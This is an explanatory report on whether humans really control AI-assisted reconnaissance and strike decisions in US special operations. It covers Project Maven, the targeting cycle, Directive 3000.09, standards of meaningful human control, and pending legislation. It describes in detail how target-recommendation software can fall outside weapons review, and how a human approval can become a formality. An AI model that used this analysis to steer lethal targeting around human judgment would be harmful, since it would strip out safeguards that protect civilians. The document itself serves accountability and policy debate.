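# Human control over reconnaissance and strike decisions in special operations that use AI

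## How special operations forces find and strike targets, and where AI comes in

Special operations forces are small, specially selected military units that carry out raids, reconnaissance and strikes, and that train and fight beside the forces of other countries. In the United States they come under Special Operations Command (SOCOM), a headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Britain, Australia, Israel and Ukraine also have such forces, but most of the public evidence is American. Since 2017 the American units have used artificial intelligence to help find targets, and they want more of it, such as software that searches video for vehicles, links one name to another, or steers a drone. Their commander says that a human will always be "in the loop". But a strike follows a long series of decisions by different people, and a human may be involved in only some of them.

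### Small teams and individual targets

SOCOM has about 72,000 people, Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on May 12, 2026 (*To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Derrick Anderson, the Pentagon civilian who oversees special operations forces, and Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands SOCOM, write in *Statement for the Record* (2026) that these forces account for three percent of the US military and under two percent of the defense budget. They say the forces exist to work in "denied and politically sensitive environments," meaning places where an enemy can keep outsiders out or where a large American presence would cause trouble for a host government. Much of the work falls below the threshold of armed conflict, and there is little time to make decisions.

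A team like that can't bring a full targeting staff. The analysts, the lawyer and often the commander are elsewhere, connected to the team by a radio or satellite link that an enemy may jam. Bradley told senators at an earlier hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), that SOCOM needs more ranges where troops can practice under heavy electronic interference, and that such ranges are hard to set up inside the United States. The team has to be able to reach anyone who must approve a strike, so bad communications make human control harder even without AI.

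The targets differ too. Conventional forces mostly aim at things such as bridges, radars and columns of tanks, while special operations forces have spent 25 years on what Bradley calls "persona targeting", the pursuit of particular people. A financier or a bomb maker can't be recognized by appearance the way a tank can. Such a person is a lawful target, if at all, because of conduct or membership that no camera can photograph. Identification therefore depends on a file that analysts build from phones, informants, travel and acquaintances, and a mistake in that file carries through every later step.

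Partner forces supply some of that file. Bradley told the April hearing that Ecuadorian partners had recently helped US forces "choose which and how to target adversaries there". Local partners know the area far better than US forces do. But they also bring their own sources and quarrels, and an American analyst may be unable to check where a name came from.

Secrecy then limits who can review the result. Senator Tim Kaine raised this in April about Operation Southern Spear, the campaign of strikes on boats that the US accuses of drug trafficking. The regional command for Latin America leads the campaign, and special operators take part. Kaine said the list of organizations that US forces may target is classified, and Anderson believed that was right. Some general instructions also have restricted distribution, including ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic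 Targeting* (2022), the manual the US services share for striking targets at short notice.

### The targeting cycle

The basic American doctrine is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, in which the results of one round are used in the next.

In the first phase of the targeting cycle, the joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, states the objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers which targets have priority, what counts as adequate identification, what actions are allowed, and which subordinates may validate targets or approve the target list. In the second phase, analysts study the enemy as a set of systems and pick out individual targets within them, and the component commanders (the heads of the air, land, sea and special operations parts of the force) nominate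 targets for the list. In the third, planners compare the available weapons and other means. In the fourth, the joint force commander makes a decision, and the components then assign forces. Units plan and carry out the mission in the fifth phase, and analysts assess its effects in the sixth.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout on the law of war and the rules of engagement but does not make the decisions. Civil affairs staff advise on protecting civilians. In April Senator Dan Sullivan described military lawyers as present at every step of the targeting behind the boat strikes, and Bradley agreed, crediting processes he said SOCOM had perfected over those 25 years. Their exchange is evidence that lawyers were present, but it doesn't show what information they had.

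Doctrine divides this process into *deliberate* and *dynamic* targeting. Deliberate targeting covers known targets for which planners have scheduled an action or put one on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, which turn up too late for the current plan, usually within the 24 hours that forces are already executing. A known commander who appears unexpectedly at a farmhouse is a dynamic target. The original guidance still applies, but the staff have to follow a shorter sequence, in which decisions normally fall as follows.

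| Step | What happens | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor or informant picks up something that may be a target | Intelligence analysts, working to the commander's priorities |
| Fix | Analysts locate it and establish what or who it is | Analysts and sensor crews, against the commander's identification criteria |
| Track | A sensor keeps it in view | Operations staff, who assign the aircraft, and its crew |
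| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate harm to civilians and check restrictions | The commander who holds strike authority, with a lawyer's advice |
| Engage | A crew or ground team applies force | The crew or team leader, who can still call it off |
| Assess | Analysts examine the result | Analysts report; the commander decides whether to strike again |

The "fix" step must achieve *positive identification*, which means reasonable certainty that the person or object is a lawful target. Analysts may have weeks to reach it in deliberate targeting but only minutes in dynamic targeting, which special operations units do a great deal.

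Special operations forces also have their own version, F3EAD (pronounced "feed"), which stands for find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate (Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD*, 2012). The U.S. Army's targeting manual covers this method and the find-fix-track sequence in separate appendices. "Finish" is the raid or strike. F3EAD differs in that the team then collects documents, phones and hard drives from the site, questions the people it has captured, and hands everything to analysts who look for the next target. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025) describes the targets as nodes in social, financial and operational networks, so the information a raid produces may be worth more than the removal of the person targeted.

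The method matured in Iraq. Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander, described its development in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. Task Force 714, the special operations unit pursuing al-Qaeda in Iraq, carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, or about ten a night. Operators and analysts examined the material from a night raid together and sometimes struck a new target immediately.

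Whoever approves ten raids a night has little time to review each one. Even before AI was introduced, the evidence for one raid came largely from earlier raids. If a team detains the wrong man, the contacts in his phone can still become candidates for the next round.

### Project Maven

The immediate reason for bringing in AI was the volume of drone video, which analysts had to watch on screens. Drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of it in 2011, according to one estimate that Shultz and Clarke cite. By 2017, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, may have been collecting around 700,000 hours a year. When Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, visited Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analyzing the video from small tactical drones, he was told that nobody was.

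The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software monitor live video, detect and classify objects, and alert an analyst to anything of interest. SOCOM's units were the first users, starting with teams from a naval special warfare group, and the early results were poor. The software could draw a box around a vehicle, a building or a person, but only about half its detections were accurate, and it had trouble telling men, women and children apart. The teams reported these problems bluntly but also saw the software's potential.

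They wanted to click on a dot that the software had placed on an object and create a target identity for it. They also wanted alerts about activity just outside the area an analyst was watching, and the ability to track an object once the software had picked it out. Some asked whether dots on the people around a targeted individual could show if they were enemy personnel or noncombatants. The project had started with "find", and these requests extended it to "fix" and "track". The question about noncombatants also bears on the legal judgment central to the cycle.

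Data problems delayed the project as much as the algorithms did. Engineers mailed hard drives to units in the field, which filled them with video and sent them to Tampa for sorting and labeling. At least 50 drives were in circulation at a time. Shultz and Clarke report that the tools later improved a great deal and that special operations leaders saw a "near-transformative effect" from the new interface. However, Clarke was assessing his own command's project, and the essay gives no later accuracy figure to compare with the early 50 percent.

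The current version of this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Besides recognizing objects, it combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff manage targets in the same software, so the people who find a target and the people who decide on it can work from one display. Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* reports that Maven is now a widely used program of record, with an established place in the defense budget. The article also calls it an Air Force Special Operations Command tool, but the project began in the Pentagon's intelligence office, with SOCOM as its first customer. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited briefly in Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’*, use of Maven surged for the 2026 strikes on Iran.

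The best-known measure of what such software can do comes from conventional forces. The AP cites a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent history, with 2,000 fewer people. This finding doesn't show whether accuracy held up with fewer people checking each target.

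### What is in use and what commanders want

At the May hearing, Slotkin asked the heads of SOCOM's Army, Air Force, Marine and Navy components for examples of AI in use now, "not like as a future thing", and their answers were much more modest than the general talk about such AI.

Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army component, said its biggest use of AI was predicting when helicopters would need maintenance. On the battlefield, his command was "really looking to employ it" first in processing surveillance information, as a tool for screening things out, but this was still a plan. Such a tool would spare analysts hours of footage of empty road. But the footage it discards would go unreviewed unless someone made a point of checking it, and could include children who walked into a building an hour earlier.

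Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command already had two tools in use. One helps analysts with full-motion video and sends their findings to the rest of the intelligence community in seconds, rather than the hours the normal process could take. The other dates from the war with Iran. On the war's first day, a small team realized that MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were at serious risk, and that top-secret intelligence that might help them was taking 20 to 30 minutes to reach a crew because people had to produce a version at the lower "secret" classification. The team automated this conversion with AI "bots", and the information now reaches the cockpit or ground control station two to three seconds after detection. Conley said data indicated that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days, but he did not give a number.

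This is the clearest public case of fielded AI in special operations, though it isn't a targeting tool. Conley described it as a way to give crews a better picture of the battlefield. A person used to read each item of information before it went to the crews. The MQ-9 crews who receive it also launch weapons, and Conley said their force destroyed hundreds of targets in recent operations.

The Navy component is using AI closer to the choice of targets. Rear Admiral Walter Allman said the component was "finding some benefits" in persona targeting, where AI deepens the understanding of networks and expands "the library of potential associates". Being someone's associate does not make a person a lawful target, and Allman did not say that it did. But candidates come from this library, so when AI expands it, analysts have more people to rule out.

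Using AI to analyze material seized in raids would speed up the "exploit" step of F3EAD. The published evidence on this use concerns tools SOCOM wants. Small Wars Journal's *America’s Special Forces Are Caught Up in the AI Craze* (2026), which summarizes an article by Stavros Atlamazoglou, lists face recognition, speaker identification and DNA profiling among the tools the command is seeking. The stated aim is faster follow-on raids.

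Major General Peter Huntley's Marines want something more ambitious, which he called "any sensor" and "any shooter". Data from national satellites, other American sensors and partner forces would appear on one screen, and the system would send it to the Joint Fires Network, which serves the whole theater. Huntley said that if the United States goes to war in the Pacific, its adversary will have a significant advantage in scale. He wants to be able to do targeting "at scale" too, but said "we are not there yet".

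AI can also be used in the drones themselves. In April Bradley said SOCOM was integrating autonomy "at every level": for sensing, for keeping watch on an objective, and for the ability "to project violence should that be required". Conley said in May that his command was strongly pursuing long-range, one-way attack weapons as part of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Shephard Media's *How US Special Operations Forces are using AI to transform modern warfare* (2026) reports that SOCOM already deploys AI tools and autonomous systems at the tactical edge, meaning with troops in the field. But Bradley told a conference in May that of all the systems on the battlefield, "very few, if any of them, are actually using true AI at the edge".

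These statements can all be true if "autonomous" covers a drone that flies itself between set points, while "true AI" means a drone that uses its onboard computer to recognize what it sees. This is a guess, because neither Bradley nor Shephard Media defines the terms. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that American special operations drones pick their own targets. But the idea shouldn't be treated as remote, since Bradley said in the same speech that SOCOM "absolutely" believes AI at the edge is possible.

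Officials also emphasize different uses of AI. SOCOM's top enlisted leader and its acquisition chief spoke at the same conference about administrative work and "mundane tasks", while an unnamed Pentagon official told the AP that the department's efforts aimed to identify targets faster and so speed up strikes. Helen Toner, who heads the Georgetown center, told the AP that both descriptions are accurate. Anyone asking whether a command "uses AI" should therefore probably also ask which steps it uses AI for.

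### Kinds of system and places for a human

Two sets of terms help with that question. One describes the machine.

A *decision-support system* sorts information or recommends actions but does not itself apply force. One example is Raven Sentry, which a special operations task force in Afghanistan deployed in 2020 to predict insurgent attacks from satellite images, news reports and social media (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*). People decided what to do about the predictions.

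Once activated, a *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. For example, a soldier locks a Javelin anti-tank missile onto a particular vehicle and fires, and the missile then guides itself to that vehicle. An *autonomous weapon* can select and engage targets after activation without further human action. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar it detects. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar.

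The other set of terms describes the human's position. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves. An MQ-9 drone, for example, fires a missile only when its crew commands it to. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. The Phalanx gun on warships can run in a mode like this, shooting at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to halt it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop it, as with a sea mine after the crew that laid it has left.

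The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe human control over one step at a time, but people tend to apply them to whole systems, or even whole forces, which causes confusion. Conley told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his intelligence tool put humans "on the loop instead of in the process the whole time". So the same MQ-9 crew can have a human on the loop for the information that reaches its screens and a human in the loop for the missile. Ferguson, at the same hearing, spoke of the human "on or in the loop" as if the choice hardly mattered. Perhaps it doesn't for a two-second warning about an air defense missile, since a late warning is worthless. It matters a great deal for an identification, because having nobody object is very different from having somebody approve it.

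The labels also don't show how much a system influences who is killed. A missile seeker that follows a chosen tank has considerable autonomy but almost no influence over that decision, while a decision-support system with no weapon may determine which ten names out of ten thousand reach a commander. US weapons policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't fix the point at which a human must be involved.

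### What Bradley promised

Bradley made his promise on May 19, 2026, at SOF Week, the special operations community's annual conference in Tampa. The moderator asked about using AI to find targets and called it a possible "holy grail". Bradley said there had to be a "reality check", then gave the assurance that made headlines: "there will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence."

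His argument for it was legal and moral. The person who decides to use lethal force, he said, needs confidence that the force will stay within the law of armed conflict, and machines "can't be held accountable". He compared AI with earlier weapons, from the sling and the bow to the Tomahawk cruise missile and small drones with "edge AI-driven targeting". The first person to throw a stone had to trust that it would hit the intended target. White and Schogol add that, according to Bradley, SOCOM tests its AI tools before deploying them. He insisted that the command does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

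Bradley's promise concerns the "engage" step of the targeting cycle. The moderator asked about finding targets, and he answered about delivering violence. He may just have been speaking loosely on a live panel. But the AP reports from the same conference that he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, as long as humans are confident that violence goes only where they intend. He evidently saw no conflict between that future and keeping a human in the loop.

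The sling comparison suggests that human control could end at launch, since a slinger's only decision is to let go of the stone. If a drone with onboard recognition is like the stone, a person would decide to launch it, and the promise would allow it to steer itself and perhaps recognize its own target from there. Bradley's statement about computers not carrying out lethal actions points toward a stricter reading, in which a person also confirms the target at the end of the flight, but he did not say which reading he meant.

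The steps before the launch matter more. Software could flag a man in drone footage, link him to a network through his phone and place him on a list, and an officer could then approve the strike. That would keep Bradley's promise as he worded it, even if nobody had checked that the man was the right target.

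## What the rules mean by human control

The main American rule on human control over weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that does not specify how much judgment is enough or at which step it must be exercised. Bradley's promise of a human in the loop whenever his forces deliver violence therefore goes further than the directive requires.

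### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or a person selects the targets. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which act without waiting for the operator, though the operator can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon need only be "intended" to keep to the operator's selection, which may be a "specific target group" instead of a single target.

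A semi-autonomous weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. For example, an armed drone is semi-autonomous if its software finds a truck, recognizes it and presents it to the crew, and a crew member then presses the button that selects it. The definition sets no minimum for how much the crew member must know or how long he or she must look.

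The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the swarm can then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem is probably worse for special operations forces, whose "group" may be several men who left a compound together and who would be harder to recognize than tanks after they separate.

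The word "intended" matters too, because some weapons could do more than their users allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon by some measures, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. In such cases, the classification depends on settings and standing instructions, which are easier to change than hardware. As a safeguard, the directive requires combatant commanders, including the head of SOCOM, to make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its permitted category without specific approval.

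Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. At the development stage, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. They also check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for input. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

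Some systems don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

All the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. An autonomous weapon that picked out people to kill would therefore need the senior review, but the three officials could approve it. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets a procedure for deciding when the military may have a weapon with no human in the loop, rather than banning such weapons.

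Just Security concludes somewhat more strongly that, on a natural reading, the US military doesn't currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons. It adds that no report contradicts this, but that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The text alone doesn't show whether this is right, because that depends on what the reviewers have approved.

The directive specifically requires SOCOM's commander to test weapons under realistic conditions, provide controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. These duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, even though those weapons are exempt from the senior review.

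### Software that only recommends targets

The directive covers weapon systems. It expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it also excludes unarmed platforms. Both of its main categories describe systems that engage targets. A decision-support system does not engage targets, so a program that searches drone video, matches a face to a name and puts that name at the top of a list isn't a weapon under these definitions. Neither is an unarmed reconnaissance drone, however much of the finding and following it does on its own.

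Targeting software might count as part of a weapon system under the directive. For the meaning of "weapon system", the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes a weapon's related equipment. The directive also lists cuing potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon can do. This argument has some force when a manufacturer builds the software into an armed drone. The directive would then cover a recognition model in the drone but not the same model on an analyst's computer. Even if the directive covered all targeting software, it would class the software as a semi-autonomous weapon, which must meet testing and design requirements but does not need senior review.

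*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap by treating the software "kill chain", the linked steps from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security raises a similar problem with what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It isn't clear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

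Other rules still apply to recommendation software. The law of armed conflict governs any strike that follows from its recommendations. The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020, which the directive repeats, require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require auditable methods and data sources. But those principles don't require named officials to sign off on a tool before it goes into use.

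### Whether the 2023 text still applies

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until September 3, and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

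Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon that the short deadline raised serious doubts about whether anyone had analyzed the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, evidently because he thought the danger could start with the recommendations.

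No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the one to read, though the Pentagon may have changed it without publishing the change. The defense act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees of changes to the directive, so their members can more easily find out.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual behind the six-phase cycle, but did not release it, so the public can still read only the 2018 edition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates the action. The change would move the human from in the loop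 to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new chapter, which is about the future. But the decisions that count as critical might not include an analyst's decision to accept the software's identification of a man, even though the strike depends on it.

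### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Outside the Pentagon, the best-known standard is *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase to the debate in a 2013 paper on British policy, which called for such control over individual attacks. The group included the word "meaningful" to exclude cases in which a person presses a button only because a light has come on. Governments and researchers quickly adopted the phrase, perhaps because they could support it without first agreeing on its meaning.

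In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favor a ban, proposed conditions for human control. A commander should have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the decision with enough time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Article 36's 2016 list includes predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment and intervention, and accountability.

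Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, gave a less demanding version in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to know that an attack is lawful. They also wanted weapons designed and operators trained so that this control is effective. Their version doesn't require anyone to watch the target until impact. Horowitz and Scharre thought that a stricter definition could rule out weapons that militaries had used for decades without much complaint, such as homing torpedoes, whose operators can't see the target area when they fire.

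The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. Tracking means that the system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing means that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. On this account, a person can be in the loop without having control. For example, a system whose operator approves targets without understanding how the software picks them might fail the tracing condition, even if every approval is on record.

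The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon live or set the limits within which it operates. A British weapon could therefore attack with nobody watching, as long as somebody had set those limits properly.

In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described a "system of control" with many layers, from law and design, through testing, training and the rules for a particular operation, to evaluation afterward. This approach usefully includes the people who determine most of what a weapon can do, long before an operator sees it. But when control is spread over so many layers, the people at each layer can rely on the others to catch mistakes. A tired officer approving a bad identification may assume that the testers caught the problem.

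A 2026 proposal would use the term "meaningful human command" instead. Read literally, this term shifts attention from the person at the controls to the officer who gives the order and sets its limits. This suits military practice, since officers have always commanded people and weapons they couldn't see. But an officer can be in command through an order given six hours earlier, so a standard that required only command would not require anyone to look at the target. Such a standard would also need to address command responsibility, the rules on when a superior is responsible for subordinates' actions.

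### Flexible or just vague

The United States has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" and kept its own. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the US standard was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment changes with the circumstances. This argument holds for some weapons. A sailor who had to approve each shot at a volley of incoming missiles would be too slow to save the ship. But a few seconds is far too little time to decide whether the driver of a car is a bomb maker. A single rule for both cases would be either too strict to defend the ship or too loose to prevent a mistaken strike on the car.

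The United States also objected to the word "control". Its 2018 paper for the UN talks described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but only presses a button, by reflex, to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Such an operator exercises little judgment, if any. This example closely matches the worry about recommendation software, and it implies that a person who merely clicks "approve" shouldn't satisfy the American standard either, at least where that standard applies.

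Critics reply that nobody can enforce a standard without knowing what it rules out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Without one, a commander can't look up how much judgment is enough, and an investigator can't easily show that there was too little.

A vague standard can work when the decisions that apply it are public. Courts have long applied "reasonable care," and people know roughly what it means because judges publish their decisions. The Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviewers do not publish theirs. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous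 weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming almost three years later. The standard's flexibility seems defensible, but it is much harder to defend when combined with secrecy, because outsiders have neither a definition nor examples from which to work one out.

### A four-part test

The published definitions of human control overlap enough to provide a short test for a person at a single step, such as identifying a target or approving a strike. The person must have information, time, the authority to refuse, and the means to stop the action.

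| Part | What to ask | Support in the published definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the person see enough, beyond the machine's conclusion, to judge whether the target is lawful? | Horowitz and Scharre's requirement of sufficient information; the directive's aim that operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" |
| Time | Can the person examine that information before having to answer? | The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's time to deliberate; Article 36's timely human judgment |
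| Authority to refuse | Does a "no", or an "I can't tell", prevent the next step? | The directive's condition that the operator keeps control over selecting targets; Horowitz and Scharre's conscious decision |
| Means to stop | Can somebody halt the attack if the facts change after approval? | The directive's definition of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements"; the Committee's way to suspend or abort |

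The directive is fairly specific about information and the means to stop a system. It requires that operators have clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions off. It sets no minimum time for a human decision, so that part of the test comes from the campaigners and academics.

Authority to refuse has the weakest basis, because none of these definitions states it explicitly. It follows from the idea of a decision, since if an operator may only answer "yes", somebody else has already made the decision. A soldier's duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order doesn't cover most of these cases, because the soldier is merely unsure. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives some further support by requiring an attack to be cancelled once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Britain, Australia and Ukraine are parties to the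 protocol, but the United States and Israel are not.

Strength in one part of human control can't make up for a shortfall in another. An officer who has an hour to decide but sees only a score is no better off than one who has ten seconds. The means to stop an attack has a limit, because some weapons, such as bullets, can't be recalled once fired. With these weapons, somebody must be able to stop the attack up to the last moment when stopping is physically possible, and the person who approves the attack should know when that moment comes.

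Suppose a special operations team leader is lying on a hillside above a road. His tablet shows a gray pickup truck with a box around it and the label "weapons transport, 91 percent". Software at a distant headquarters has nominated the truck as a target because it matched the truck to one that carried rockets the night before. The officer who can authorize a strike asks the team leader to confirm the target. An armed drone with a remote crew is overhead.

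The team leader can confirm that there is a gray pickup, but not that it is the same one as last night, because only the software links the two. He also doesn't know that the drone lost sight of the truck for 40 minutes, because the label doesn't show it. His information is therefore inadequate. It would be much better if he could open the truck's track and see the gap, but he would still need a way to find out what happened during those 40 minutes.

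He also needs time to open it. The truck is two minutes from a town, and headquarters wants an answer in 30 seconds. If nobody can check the identification before the truck gets there, nobody has established that the truck is a lawful target. The deadline doesn't change that, even though a commander could reasonably think that the town makes speed essential.

Suppose the team leader replies, "I can't confirm." If headquarters then calls off the strike, he had authority to refuse. If the officer goes ahead, relying on the software's label, the team leader's part was a formality, and the test must be applied to the officer instead, starting with what the officer could see. Now suppose the team leader confirms, and two children then climb into the back of the truck. He can stop the strike only if he has a working radio link to someone who can tell the drone's crew to hold fire.

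In the worst version of this scenario, the team leader has poor information and no time, and his doubts make no difference. One person still confirms the target, another authorizes the strike and a crew fires the missile, so a human is in the loop of the "delivery of violence" throughout. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't require a senior review, because an operator selects the individual target, which makes the missile semi-autonomous at most, and the software that nominates the truck isn't a weapon.

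### Congress and the United Nations

Congress may turn the Pentagon's standard for human judgment into law. For fiscal year 2026, the standard remained Pentagon policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished on June 10, 2026, would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it does not appear intended to limit them.

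The draft explains the phrase in more detail than the directive does. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record target selection data and logic. These records would be important to an investigator in the case of the gray pickup, because they ought to show the 40-minute gap. A separate repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

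These provisions help meet the four-part test's requirements for information and a means to stop. They don't set a minimum time for decisions or protect an operator who refuses. The final text's definition of covered systems will determine whether they apply to software that only recommends targets. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

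The draft has one absolute prohibition, on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left this out. The committee thus distinguished recommending from deciding and, like Bradley, drew the line at the delivery of violence.

None of this is law yet. According to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, negotiators are still combining the House and Senate versions into a final bill, and they could change or drop the human-judgment clause. If they do, its supporters will soon be in a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers in November. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027.

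International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Just Security attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. A 2025 draft text combined the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

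On November 21, 2026, the governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat, which covers UN diplomacy, reported that experts have two years to write a text and that the meeting didn't decide whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision doesn't restrict any weapon today. Since the talks are about weapons that select and engage targets, even an agreed text might not cover the software that nominated the pickup.

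### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that supply the software can also set limits, or try to. Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products.

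Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. According to the report, the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The dispute therefore appears to have been about a possible future use.

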